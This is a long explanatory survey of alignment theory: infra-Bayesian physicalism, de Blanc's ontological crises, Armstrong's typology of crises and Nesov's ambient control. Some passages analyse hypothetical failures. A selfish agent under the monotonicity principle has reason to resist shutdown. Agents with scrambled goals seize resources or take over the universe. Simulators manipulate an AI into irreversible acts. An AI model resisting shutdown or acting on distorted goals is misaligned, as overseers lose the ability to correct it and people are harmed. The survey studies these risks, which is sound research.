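According to *The Role of Physics in UDT*, the ontology problem disappears because U′ translates between the two ontologies. This is true for two encodings of the same game, where the translator only has to flip bits. An agent that valued diamonds and discovered quantum fields would need a translator from fields to atoms that was short enough to have a noticeable weight and required little enough computation for the agent to run. Kosoy gave no example like this. Her approach avoids part of De Blanc's problem, though, because the agent never has to replace its goal. If it abandons T for a better theory, it can return to the exact sum and approximate it again with the same U.

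### The missing sequel

A physical theory also needs a bridge rule, which specifies how the world gives rise to what the agent sees. Kosoy left this for her next post, where she planned to introduce a "Cartesian approximation" that treats the agent separately from the rest of the universe. She then planned to cover quantum mechanics, followed by eternal inflation, a cosmological theory in which some parts of space never stop expanding rapidly. The post on physics was labelled "Part I", but no Part II seems to have appeared.

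*Identity and quining in UDT*, which Kosoy posted the following month, is also about how an agent locates itself, but it uses the agent's precursor and doesn't mention the Cartesian approximation. In a comment on that post, she wrote that a realistic AI has to account for a formal description of its own hardware. She thought the natural way to introduce this description was through a precursor that averages over all theories of physics containing that hardware. Kosoy later returned to the problem with Appel in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, where they locate the agent by asking which computations the physical universe runs. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies their framework to quantum theory.

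## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: deriving which computations run from a physical hypothesis

The laws of physics describe fields and particles without singling out any observer. An agent that wants to predict its own inputs therefore also needs a bridge rule that translates fields into pixel values and its motor commands back into fields. Kosoy and Appel think this rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws themselves. If so, an agent that weights hypotheses by simplicity has to count the true hypothesis about its world as complex, even though the reason for favoring simplicity was that the world follows simple laws.

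In infra-Bayesian physicalism, published in 2021, each hypothesis describes the whole universe from no one's point of view. A mathematical operation then determines, without bridge rules, which computations that universe runs, including the agent's own. The physical hypothesis therefore determines the list of programs, which Dai's agent has to be given.

### What a bridge rule costs

Kosoy and Appel argue that a long rule is a much bigger problem for other kinds of learning than for prediction. A predictor makes at most about one more mistake for each extra bit in the rule. But if an agent gets a reward only for entering the right password, each extra digit multiplies the number of possible passwords by ten.

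Bridge rules also distort what the agent believes. Suppose someone throws a towel over its camera. An agent that describes the world through its pixels has to take seriously the hypothesis "ordinary physics until every pixel is black, then a different fine-structure constant", because it is only slightly longer than "ordinary physics". A physicist would dismiss the hypothesis, since a law that mentions one particular camera is extremely contrived.

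Kosoy gave a more alarming example in a 2022 podcast interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Intelligent beings in some other universe could simulate our AI and write its inputs somewhere that is easy to describe, such as the spins of certain electrons. If this shortens the bridge rule by 100 bits, the AI will think the simulation about 10^30 times as likely as it otherwise would. The simulators could then feed it accurate data until a false prediction would lead it to do something irreversible in our universe.

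An agent defined by its inputs and outputs also takes its own existence for granted, so it can't ask where it came from. People can ask this, and they find the theory of evolution more credible because it explains why they exist.

These are all problems of naturalized induction, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's term for learning about a world that contains the learner. UDT avoids some of these problems by putting the agent inside its world programs, but the designer must still define value at the lowest level of the world.

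Kosoy and Appel considered adding a map to each hypothesis, from its physical states to the things the agent values. They rejected this because such a map is another bridge rule. A hypothesis could include, with little added complexity, a law that the fine-structure constant doubles if all paperclips are red, and simulators could store a picture of a world full of paperclips where a short map would point to it. The extractors in Kosoy's 2015 method seem open to the same objection, because shorter extractors also get more weight.

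### A lamp and two programs

A physicalist hypothesis has two parts. The first is a set of possible physical states or histories. This set can differ between hypotheses, so one hypothesis may describe tennis balls and another quantum fields. The second is a set of joint probability distributions over these states and the outputs of programs. The agent doesn't assign probabilities to the distributions themselves. It judges each policy by the highest expected loss under any distribution in the set, where loss is the opposite of utility.

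This use of sets makes the theory "infra-Bayesian". *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains that infra-Bayesianism is meant for agents that do not or cannot consider the true environment possible when they start learning. An agent too small to hold a complete model of its world is one example.

For example, let A and B be programs that each test whether a different large number is prime, returning 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. A machine runs A and lights a lamp if the answer is 1. Nothing runs B. The agent knows how the machine works but has no opinion about whether either number is prime, so its hypothesis contains every distribution over the combinations below.

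| Lamp | Outputs of A and B that the hypothesis allows | What the lamp's state determines |
|---|---|---|
| On | (1, 0) or (1, 1) | A returns 1 |
| Off | (0, 0) or (0, 1) | A returns 0 |

The bridge transform determines which programs are running. To each combination of outputs and lamp state, it adds a set α of output pairs compatible with that lamp state. The actual outputs must be in α, and replacing them with any other pair in α must give a case that the hypothesis allows. If the lamp is on, α can contain both (1, 0) and (1, 1), but not (0, 1), because the hypothesis rules out a lit lamp when A returns 0. Every permitted α therefore fixes A's output, so this universe runs A, but α need not fix B's output.

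With probabilities, the condition applies to whole distributions over outputs, sets α and physical states. For any rule that replaces some outputs with others, applying it to the distribution and discarding the cases where the new outputs fall outside α must give a result in the original set. That set may include distributions whose probabilities add up to less than 1. Suppose the lamp is faulty and comes on with probability 0.9 if A returns 1 and 0.2 if A returns 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", so the probability that this universe isn't running A is at most 0.3.

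The agent's lack of opinion about B is essential. Suppose the hypothesis were a single distribution in which B returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. Replacing every 0 with a 1 would make B return 1 with probability 1, which this hypothesis doesn't allow. Every α would then have to fix B's output, and B would count as running even though nothing in the world depends on it. The same would be true of all other programs.

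An agent that is certain of B's output would also count B as running. Kosoy and Appel therefore ask whether which computations run is an objective fact or depends on what the agent knows. They suggest that it may be objective, because an agent that has learned B's output is part of the universe, so the universe now contains a record of that output. They have not turned this suggestion into a formal result. The question matters for an AI that is supposed to share a person's goals, because the AI and the person would have to agree on which computations are running.

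### How the agent finds itself

The agent's own source code is one of the programs. It takes a history of actions and observations as input and returns the next action. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent supposes that its code returns "lift the left hand" when the input includes a red room, then that it returns "lift the right hand". If the physical world would differ between the two cases, the universe runs the agent on that input, so the hypothesis predicts the red room. The designer doesn't have to specify where in the universe the agent is.

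As in UDT, the agent chooses a policy in advance and never deletes a hypothesis. A hypothesis in which the agent's code never runs has almost no influence on the choice, because no policy would make a difference there. A hypothesis has more influence if it makes the agent's existence likely, so a theory such as evolution gains influence by explaining that existence. Hypotheses in which every possible history happens somewhere usually have little influence too, since everything happens whatever the agent does. Dai had to presume that programs containing Boltzmann brains have very low weights. Kosoy and Appel derive something similar from how the agent makes decisions, although they admit that it fails for some contrived loss functions.

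In Kosoy's theory, a universe either runs the agent on a given input or it doesn't, perhaps with some probability, and the number of copies doesn't matter. Kosoy told Filan that there is no clear way to count them. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies, but a single computer that does every step twice to catch errors is harder to classify.

Kosoy and Appel depart from UDT in one respect, by limiting which responses an agent takes responsibility for. A UDT agent chooses for every program that calls it with a given input, including any that supply false memories. An agent that must allow for false memories can't trust its memory, so it can't be sure it has learned anything. Kosoy and Appel's agent takes responsibility for its response to a history only if the universe also ran it on every earlier stage of that history, the remembered actions are ones it would have taken, and its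 computer has been giving correct results. They call this definition tentative.

To combine hypotheses, the agent applies the bridge transform to each one, drops the physical states, and mixes the results according to its prior. Suppose it gives weight 3/4 to the lamp hypothesis and 1/4 to one in which a pattern in some quantum field records B's output. The two hypotheses share no physical states, but both are now about A and B. If the agent's loss is 1 when B doesn't run and 0 when it does, its worst expected loss is 3/4.

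Observations can favor one physical hypothesis over another, so the theory lets evidence bear on which programs belong on the list. The programs' weights still depend on a prior over hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel recommend a simplicity prior but leave defining a natural one to later work. Any such prior would presumably depend on the choice of universal machine, as the universal prior does.

They also considered whether an ordinary predictor such as AIXI could discover physicalism as one of its hypotheses. Such a hypothesis has to include the agent's own source code, but no computer can run AIXI, so it has no finite code to include. Kosoy later told Filan that an agent with access to a separate computer might be able to do this with a short version of its code.

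### Goals about computations

Physical states differ from one hypothesis to another, so the agent can't define its goal in terms of them. Kosoy and Appel instead define the loss in terms of which computations run and what they return. A selfish agent cares about the inputs on which its own code runs, while an agent that cares about other people wants the universe to run computations that amount to those people living well.

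For gliders in the Game of Life, the relevant program computes a cell's state from earlier cells. The agent considers finite pieces of a Game of Life history, each including all the earlier cells needed to compute its later ones. A piece counts as real if the universe runs the computations that produce it. This avoids a weakness in Kosoy's 2015 approach, in which writing down a promising starting pattern could be worth as much as simulating it. The marks on a page with only a starting pattern would be the same whatever the later ticks contained, so the page doesn't run the computations for those ticks.

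A diamond maximizer needs a theory of physics and a definition of diamond within it. The designer could define diamond by its material properties in classical physics, or by its molecular structure in simple quantum mechanics. These definitions may agree in our universe but not in others, and Kosoy and Appel regard the choice between them as a matter of definition. The agent then wants the universe to run simulations of the chosen theory that contain a lot of diamond. Kosoy and Appel had not worked out how to handle a theory that involves chance.

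Such a goal remains defined when the agent's physics changes. If the agent replaces a theory of atoms with one of quantum fields, it still has a loss for every set of running computations. But Kosoy and Appel note that the computations running under a hypothesis might not include those that define diamond. A universe of quantum fields might behave almost like one made of classical atoms without depending on the exact output of the classical program. Its diamonds would then not affect the loss, and the designer would still have to find a program that the universe runs.

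The approach also assumes that everything valuable is a computation. Filan asked about two universes, a quantum one containing a simulation of a classical world and a classical one containing a simulation of a quantum world. Kosoy agreed that the agent can't prefer one to the other if the same computations run in both. She said one could find this objectionable, or liberating because it removes the need to say how a thing differs from its simulation. Someone who wants a real diamond rather than a simulated one can't express that preference in this theory.

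### Why more computation could never be worse

Under the 2021 bridge transform, the agent can be sure that a program is running but never that it isn't. In the lamp example, α may contain both (1, 0) and (1, 1), but it may also contain only (1, 1), which would mean that B is running as well. Kosoy and Appel wanted this because a finer description of the world might reveal more computations, such as B running on structures smaller than quantum fields.

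The agent always prepares for the worst case, so it can't usefully want a program not to run. Suppose a button starts two simulations, one of a person suffering and one of a person having a pleasant day. The loss is 10 if the suffering happens, plus 1 if the pleasant day doesn't happen.

| Choice | Loss if only the programs known to be running are running | Worst case under the 2021 transform |
|---|---|---|
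| Press the button | 10 | 10 |
| Leave it alone | 1 | 11 |

If the agent doesn't press the button, the worst case is that the suffering is already happening somewhere and the pleasant day isn't, so it presses the button. Kosoy and Appel concluded that we might as well require the loss never to increase when more computations run, and called this the monotonicity principle. For an agent that follows this principle, nothing can be worse than the destruction of everything it cares about, and adding a separate world can never do harm. If the agent is selfish, its own death is the worst outcome, which gives it a reason to resist being shut down.

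Many people would say that some lives are worse than no life at all. Kosoy and Appel called this conflict odd and offered four possible explanations, roughly in order of plausibility.

- Humans may not be physicalist agents. Evolution had no need to make them so, and they took centuries to stop regarding their own minds as special.
- The formalism may be wrong. One could keep only the cases in which as few programs as possible are running, but the agent's conclusions would then no longer fit together properly when it refined its description of the world.
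- An agent has never died before, so it should give some probability to surviving in some form. What looks like a preference for death could be a belief that death isn't really the end.
- Perhaps people should accept the principle.

One reader defended the last option on evolutionary grounds. Intense suffering once warned our ancestors of threats to their survival and reproduction, and the wish not to exist may be a side effect of how strongly evolution made us avoid suffering. This might explain the wish, but it doesn't show that it is mistaken.

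Kosoy and Appel also argued that an AI that obeyed the principle might do little damage. It would choose wrongly between destroying everything and an even worse future, but it would face that choice only if something had already gone badly wrong. It might also create several separate worlds, some of them terrible, though it would usually have no incentive to. They noted an exception for an AI that serves several people, which might give each person a separate world. Alice's could then contain things that Bob would consider atrocities. A year later, Kosoy still considered the principle the strongest objection to the theory, and every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

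The principle did have one use, in interpreting quantum mechanics. Kosoy told Filan that she had sketched a version of the theory in which every measurable quantity has a definite value. Each value follows the usual probabilities on its own, but the hypothesis doesn't specify how the values are correlated. For an agent that obeys the principle, the worst case is the one in which the universe runs the fewest computations, and Kosoy believed this would reproduce the standard predictions. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024) developed the idea with examples and theorems, but called the framework still somewhat tentative.

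### The 2025 revision

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) uses mathematics by Kosoy to remove the restriction. It calls the original operation the liberal bridge transform and introduces a conservative one, which starts from the cases that leave as many outputs open as the hypothesis permits. With the lamp on, α is now {(1, 0), (1, 1)}, so A is running and B isn't. In the button example, the agent compares a loss of 10 with a loss of 1 and doesn't press the button.

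This is close to the second of the four explanations, and it has the drawback that Kosoy and Appel expected. Suppose there is only one possible physical state, and the agent knows nothing about what A returns. The conservative transform then implies that A isn't running. If the agent narrows its hypothesis to one in which A returns 1, the transform implies that A is running. More information has led to a conclusion that was previously ruled out. The liberal transform avoids this because it never ruled anything out.

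Under either transform, an agent can't be certain of a computation's result unless the computation runs. 7 × 9 counts as not running only if nothing in the physical universe depends on the answer, which means that nobody works it out in their head, types it into a working calculator or arranges 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid. This standard makes it hard to leave a simple program off the list, but a detailed simulation of a particular person's brain could easily be left off.

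*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also proves a rule about which programs must appear together. If, under a hypothesis, one program runs only when a second returns 0, and the second has two possible outputs, then the second must be running too. A designer writing the list by hand could easily include the first program and forget the second.

The revision also allows more goals. Under the original rules, a selfish agent whose copies saw different things could care only about the best-off copy. It can now care about the other copies, or about how the copies fare on average.

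The largest remaining gap is the lack of a theory of learning. The case for deriving the list from a physical hypothesis depends on the agent being able to find a good hypothesis, and the 2025 revision still has no proof that it can. Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that a simple guarantee should be provable: if the agent can run an experiment that reveals which universe it is in, with almost no loss, it will do about as well as if it had known from the start. But many real experiments do involve some loss, and an agent might have to risk something irreversible to learn which computations its universe runs.

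## De Blanc's robot: carrying a goal into a new ontology

Kosoy and Appel looked for a goal that would still apply after any change in an agent's theory of physics. Ten years earlier, de Blanc had assumed that a designer would define the goal in a model the designer understands, and had tried to translate that goal into the better model an agent later adopts.

De Blanc first considered avoiding translation. An agent's possible inputs stay the same whatever its model, so a designer could define utility over inputs, as AIXI does with its reward. He found this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, produced by a system that the agent may try to manipulate.

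### Matching two models

De Blanc's method covers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation that depends only on the new state. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old model has tables T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁. Both models must use the same actions and observations.

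The designer has defined a utility function U on the old states. De Blanc looks for a map φ that translates each new state into a probability distribution over old ones. The utility of a new state s is then the average utility of its old counterparts:

U′(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × U(r), summed over the old states r.

De Blanc wanted the map φ to depend only on the models' structure, not on their states' labels. If the two models have the same structure, φ should pair off their states exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, the pairing should be nearly exact. He expected some resemblance because both models describe the same reality.

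To find φ, he adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not exactly reverse φ. With a good pair of maps, each model can simulate the other. Suppose we translate a state of the new model into the old model, apply an action there and translate the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's prediction for that action. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' predictions of what the agent will observe should also agree.

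De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q), a standard measure of how badly a distribution Q approximates a distribution P. If P is certain of one outcome, D is minus the logarithm of the probability that Q gives it. In base 2, that is zero if Q is also certain, one bit if Q gives the outcome a probability of one half, and infinite if Q rules it out. He chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimize

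Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The sums run over the actions x, each D adds up the divergences for all starting states, and one reads each product from right to left. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in both observation terms, but his text describes the version above.)

### The corridor

In de Blanc's only worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it moves into a wall. It sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It wants to stand at the right end, so the fourth square has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

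De Blanc thought the most plausible answer was that the robot should stand at the right end of the longer corridor. One could argue, less plausibly, for the square next to it, since the corridor is longer than expected. Any other answer seemed counterintuitive to him.

He searched for the maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that reduce the total. Different runs gave different answers, so he took the best of ten. The table gives the resulting φ and the utilities that follow from it. The last column uses a goal that is not de Blanc's, in which the old squares are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right.

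| New square | Old counterpart | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if each old square is worth 1 more than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 | About 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

With the original goal, the robot goes to the right end, as de Blanc hoped. The models match well in some places and poorly in others. Moving right from new square 4 leads to square 5. In the old model, the same move leads from square 3 to square 4, which φ⁻¹ translates back into new square 5, so the match is exact. Moving right from new square 3 should lead to square 4, but translating into the old model and back gives this a probability of only 0.36, a penalty of about 1.5 bits. No pair of maps could remove all the penalties, because the ends are three moves apart in the old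 model and four in the new one.

The penalties also explain why φ splits the middle square. Suppose φ translated new square 3 into old square 2 alone, and φ⁻¹ stayed the same. A move to the left would then lead to old square 1 and back to new square 1. The correct answer, new square 2, would have almost no probability, so the divergence would be very large.

De Blanc noted that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. The old model's two inner squares return to themselves with a probability of about 0.85, but the new model's middle square does so with a probability of only 0.276. It is more likely to end up as the square on its left (0.360) or on its right (0.355). The translation loses much of the information about where in the middle of the corridor the robot is.

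The goal in this example is also unusually easy to translate. In both models, the robot sees the right end only when it is there, so the observations almost determine the translation. A goal can instead depend on something the observations never reveal. Suppose that in both models a sealed drawer either contains a diamond or is empty. The robot sees the same thing in either case, and no action opens the drawer or changes its contents. The total penalty is zero whether φ translates "full" into "full" and "empty" into "empty" or swaps them. De Blanc's method therefore can't determine whether a robot that wanted the drawer full in the old model should want it full or empty in the new one.

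### Objections to the map

De Blanc wrote that he aimed to open the problem of ontological crises, not to solve it, and he called his method ad hoc. It applies only to one class of models and takes too much computation for large ones. He left open how to efficiently match large models that have a complex internal structure. He also left open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, if the models use time steps of different lengths, or if a model is continuous.

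In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a 2011 LessWrong discussion, one contributor considered even this search for specific algorithms doomed or at least highly premature, because choosing an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc had used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which usually changes if the two distributions are swapped. De Blanc does specify the order, treating each model's own tables as the truth and the translations as approximations, but he doesn't explain why he prefers this measure to others. A different measure could produce a different map and so a different goal.

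A later LessWrong post raised two quibbles. The smaller was that the agent shouldn't need to construct φ, because the evidence for a new model usually suggests how it relates to the old one. For example, special relativity limits relative speeds to the speed of light, but it also specifies how to combine them. Two speeds of half the speed of light combine to four fifths of the speed of light, instead of adding up to all of it. A physicist who accepts the theory therefore learns how the old velocities relate to the new ones. The objection is reasonable for an agent that changes its model after doing experiments, but it is less helpful to a designer who has to translate the goal before the agent has done any experiments.

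The bigger quibble was that even a correct map can produce the wrong goal. Suppose a robot lives on a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and the utility of each position is its number. It then finds that there are a hundred positions, 0 to 99, ten for each old one. If φ translates each new position into the old one that contains it, positions 40 to 49 all have a utility of 4, and position 50 has a utility of 5. The robot gains nothing by moving from 40 to 49, but gains a full unit of utility by moving from 49 to 50. The designer presumably wanted utility to rise steadily.

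One reply was that de Blanc's map gives probabilities, so utility can change gradually from one old position to the next. In the corridor, it does so only partly. With the goal in the last column of the table, the steps to the right are worth 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. This is smoother than a jump, but the unevenness comes from how the two models happen to match, not from the original goal.

The post proposed a prior over utility functions. The robot would choose the function with the highest prior probability among those that preserve each old position's utility as the average over the new positions inside it. On the line, a function that starts at −0.45 and rises by 0.1 at every position meets this condition. For example, positions 40 to 49 average 4. With a prior that favors smooth functions, the robot would choose something like it. The prior could also favor simple functions, or ones that respect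 the symmetries of the new model.

The post called such a prior a set of "meta-preferences", and acknowledged that the name doesn't explain how to construct them. Suppose a robot prefers a guaranteed amount of some resource to an even chance of double that amount or nothing, and then discovers a new resource. The old goal doesn't determine whether the robot should be equally cautious about the new one, and the post held that there is no predetermined right answer. The designer has to supply one, directly or through the meta-preferences.

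### When translation fails

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, considered how badly a translation could go wrong in the case of an agent that wants to maximize pleasure over time and believes in Newton's physics. This is the first example in his informal typology of crises. *Ontological crisis*, a list of LessWrong posts on the subject, dates the typology to October 2011. In relativity, moving clocks run slow, so "over time" no longer has a single meaning. Depending on the translation, the agent might accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light, or forbid them to move.

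| Result of the crisis | Armstrong's estimate of the danger |
|---|---|
| The agent can't understand the world | None, but this is very unlikely, since the agent's own reasoning led it to the new model |
| The agent understands the world, but its goal is scrambled and nothing it does affects the utility | Low |
| The goal is scrambled, but the agent can affect the utility | Very high, though people might notice the change |
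| The new goal resembles the old one with a lot of noise | Maximal, because people might not notice |
| The new goal resembles the old one with a little noise | High, though some safety precautions might survive |

Commenters objected to the low estimate in the second row. Armstrong had expected such an agent to become inert. One commenter thought it more likely to act for the sake of improbable worlds in which it could affect its utility, or to gather resources to find out whether it could. Another imagined an agent that cares only about moving one speck of dust on a distant planet, and only if the planet meets some very unlikely condition. That agent would still take over the universe in case the speck is there. A third pointed out that parts of the agent, such as a system that manages its memory, might keep pursuing their own tasks after the main goal stopped guiding them.

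Commenters also questioned whether the change of model is the real difficulty. One thought that how an agent extends its values to new situations matters well before any crisis, and that if this goes well early on, it will probably keep going well. In a 2016 post, Armstrong suggested that an ontological crisis may be the same problem as bad behavior outside the training environment. In both cases, the regular features the agent relied on are missing.

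### Can an updateless agent have a crisis?

According to a further comment on Armstrong's typology, some agents cannot have a crisis. If a designer specifies an agent's prior and utility function in the same ontology, the agent can never abandon that ontology. When evidence doesn't fit, the agent will either become increasingly confused or, if its prior is rich enough, model the evidence in terms of the original ontology. Its utility function still applies unchanged, but may no longer correspond to reality as the designer intended.

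A UDT agent is like this, since S never revises its list of programs or its utility function. Suppose S wants diamonds and its list contains three programs.

- An atomic world consists of classical atoms, in a format in which U can count diamonds.
- A quantum world contains nothing in that format, so U gives every history the same utility, 7.
- A computer world also consists of classical atoms, but they form a vast computer that simulates the quantum world, including S. Its memory happens to store each 1 as a carbon atom bonded to four others, which U counts as diamond.

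S sees clear evidence of quantum physics. It can make diamonds in the ordinary way or rearrange its surroundings so that the computer simulating them would need to store as many 1s as possible.

| Program | Weight | Does it give S the quantum evidence? | Utility if S makes diamonds | Utility if S rearranges its surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic world | 0.6 | No | Unaffected | Unaffected |
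| Quantum world | Just under 0.4 | Yes | 7 | 7 |
| Computer world | 10^−15 | Yes | 2 | 5 |

The policy of rearranging has the higher expected utility, by 3 × 10^−15. All of this difference comes from the computer world, so that world determines S's choice despite its tiny weight. A weight of 10^−100 would lead to the same choice. If U could count diamonds in the quantum world and S could make a million of them there, making diamonds would add about 400,000 to expected utility, and the computer world would hardly matter.

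S has made no mistake about physics. If it updated on the evidence, it would be almost certain that it was in the quantum world. More evidence wouldn't change its choice, because the quantum world and the computer world give it identical inputs. S is the commenter's agent that models its observations in the old terms, and it behaves much as AIXI-atomic did. S also supports the objection to Armstrong's low estimate, because it isn't inert even though it can't affect its goal in any likely world.

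Without the computer world on the list, every response to the quantum evidence would have the same expected utility, and S's behavior would depend on how it breaks ties. This is perhaps the closest S can come to confusion. Under UDT, though, the atomic world can also influence S's response. Suppose it contains a predictor like Omega, which makes one extra diamond there if it predicts that S would respond to quantum evidence by making diamonds. The extra diamond is worth 0.6 to S, far more than anything at stake in the computer world, so S now makes diamonds. That is the right response in the quantum world, but S chooses it only for the extra diamond in the atomic world, which its evidence has ruled out.

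One LessWrong reader wondered whether a designer could deliberately tie an agent's values to its original ontology while letting it build any models of the world. The three programs show the risk of this, because S understands quantum physics but can use that knowledge only to pursue diamonds made of classical atoms.

A fixed list therefore prevents the crisis de Blanc described, but the difficulty then arises when someone writes the list. De Blanc suggested treating uncertainty about which model is right and uncertainty about which state the world is in as one kind of uncertainty. The designer would then specify a single large model, give utilities to some of its states and have the agent extend them to the rest. For UDT, the designer would write U for the atomic program and the agent would extend it to the quantum one.

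De Blanc's map can't carry a goal between arbitrary world programs. It requires each model to take labelled actions and return labelled observations, but a world program takes no arguments and contains the agent inside it. The designer would have to separate the agent from its environment in each program before comparing them. The map also gives every new state an old counterpart, however poor the match. A program with nothing like a corridor in it would still receive utilities from the corridor, and if those utilities varied between states, the agent would have a reason to act on them.

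### Letting the preference shift

A contributor to another LessWrong discussion suggested relaxing the requirement that an updateless agent keep its original preference. An agent that has learned something about its world follows a policy chosen by a second agent that knows less. The second agent coordinates versions of the first across different possible worlds, since they all follow it. In ordinary UDT, the second agent ignores the first agent's observations but shares its preference. The contributor thought the second agent could also drop the original preference and the laws of the original world, and pursue a version of the preference changed by an ontological shift.

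For example, one version of a diamond-making robot might have found evidence for atoms and another for quantum fields. Both could follow a second agent that chooses a plan for both robots and whose goal refers to neither atoms nor quantum fields. The first agent must be willing to accept this arrangement in advance, knowing what sort of agent the second one is but not what policy it will choose.

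This would allow the preference to change without discarding any worlds. But the robot still has to recognize an acceptable version of its goal in unfamiliar terms. If it can judge only by how many atomic diamonds the second agent would make, it will choose an agent that cares about the computer world, as before. The suggestion puts the translation in a different agent but doesn't include a way to carry it out or check it.

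### Concepts that carry over

De Blanc's method compares two models, so it needs both to be available. A designer who can't foresee the later models needs a test that uses only the old model and guarantees that a concept will have a counterpart in whatever model replaces it. Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents provide such a test under certain conditions.

A natural latent is a variable that fully explains the connection between two parts of the world and whose value you can work out from either part alone. As with Alice's and Bob's variables, any new model that makes the same predictions about the two parts and explains their connection must determine the natural latent's value.

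Suppose the walls of de Blanc's corridor are either red or blue, and the robot can see the color from each end. The color is then a natural latent between the views from the two ends. Any model that makes the same predictions about these views, and fully explains why they match, must contain the color in some form, whether its corridor has four squares or five. A goal of having red walls would therefore have a counterpart in the new model.

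The robot's position has no such guarantee, because the theorem requires the two models to make the same predictions about the parts in question, and these models disagree about how many moves separate the ends. This is a serious restriction, since an agent often replaces a model because its predictions have failed. But the models may disagree about everything else. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that where a theory already predicts correctly, scientists could use natural latents to check that their concepts will survive in later theories.

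In Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example, the conditions hold only approximately. Carol considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches usually give the same answer, and knowing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the majority in the other, compared with one bit for the result of a fair coin toss. So any variable that fully explains the connection between the batches determines the majority in the first to within about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell had earlier worked with a more probabilistic definition of natural latents, but found that it gave much less satisfying guarantees of stability.

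Many connections have no natural latent, even approximately. For instance, two sisters' heights are related, but neither height reveals a shared fact that accounts for the whole relation.

The outcome of the three-program example could change if diamond were a natural latent between two parts of the quantum world. The computer world simulates the quantum world exactly, so both programs make the same predictions about those parts. Any variable that explains the connection between the parts in either program must then determine how much diamond there is. A utility function defined on this quantity would count a million diamonds in both programs if S made them, and S would make them. The simulated diamonds would then count as much as the others, which some designers would not want.

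To write this utility function, the designer would still have to find the two parts in each program's execution history. The same difficulty arises with the sealed drawer. The left and right halves of a diamond might each show that the drawer is full, even though the robot can't see inside. But the theorem applies to those halves only if the variables that describe them are already matched between the old and new models.

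## Preferences defined without world programs

Kosoy's agents, the diamond maximizer and de Blanc's robot all start with descriptions of worlds, and someone then has to find what is valuable in them. Two proposals start with the preference instead. In 2010 Vladimir Nesov defined an agent's preference as a set of axioms about a single number. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) argues that an agent can assign utilities directly to the events it can think about, even if it cannot describe a complete world.

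### Controlling a program that takes no arguments

Nesov started from UDT's world programs, which take no arguments. The code of such a program fixes its result, so it isn't obvious what an agent can control. *Controlling Constant Programs* explains this with a version of Newcomb's problem. The agent is a program, `agent()`, that returns 1 to take only the large box and 2 to take both. The predictor runs a second program, `agent2()`, which always returns the same number as `agent()` but may have entirely different code. The world program, `world2()`, puts $1,000,000 in the large box unless `agent2()` returns 2. It returns the amount in the large box, plus $1,000 from the small one if `agent()` returns 2.

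The agent knows this code and knows that the two programs agree. Instead of running the world program, it tries to prove what follows from each answer it could give:

- If `agent()` = 1, then `agent2()` = 1, so the large box is full and `world2()` = 1,000,000.
- If `agent()` = 2, then `agent2()` = 2, so the large box is empty and `world2()` = 1,000.

Nesov calls the two statements together a "moral argument" for returning 1. The agent returns 1, and the result is 1,000,000.

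One of the two statements has a false premise, because the agent returns 1. In standard logic a false premise implies anything, so it is also true that if `agent()` = 2, then `world2()` is a billion. An agent that relied on this would take both boxes. But to prove the statement about the billion this way, the agent would first have to prove that it won't return 2. If it had time left, it could then prove the statement and return 2 after all, which contradicts the first proof. A consistent agent therefore can't find such a proof in time to use it. One contributor to the discussion described a safeguard in which the agent takes any action as soon as it proves that it won't take it, so that sound reasoning can never rule an action out in advance.

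The world in which this agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000 is logically impossible, yet the agent can reason about it without reaching a contradiction. Nesov concluded that nobody needs to list such alternatives or assign them utilities. The designer defines the actual environment and its utility, and the alternatives appear in the agent's proofs.

He called this ambient control because the agent acts from no particular location. It controls anything with properties it can infer from statements about its own decision. Nesov's *Ambient Decision Theory* describes the resulting theory as a variant of UDT that replaces the mathematical intuition subroutine with first-order logic, the standard formal language for mathematical proofs. This makes the agent's reasoning explicit, but Dai's subroutine could at least assign a probability to a statement that nobody had time to prove. A reader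 of *Controlling Constant Programs* thought the most pressing question was what to do in worlds too complicated for such proofs, and suggested a system for uncertain proofs.

### Preference as a set of axioms

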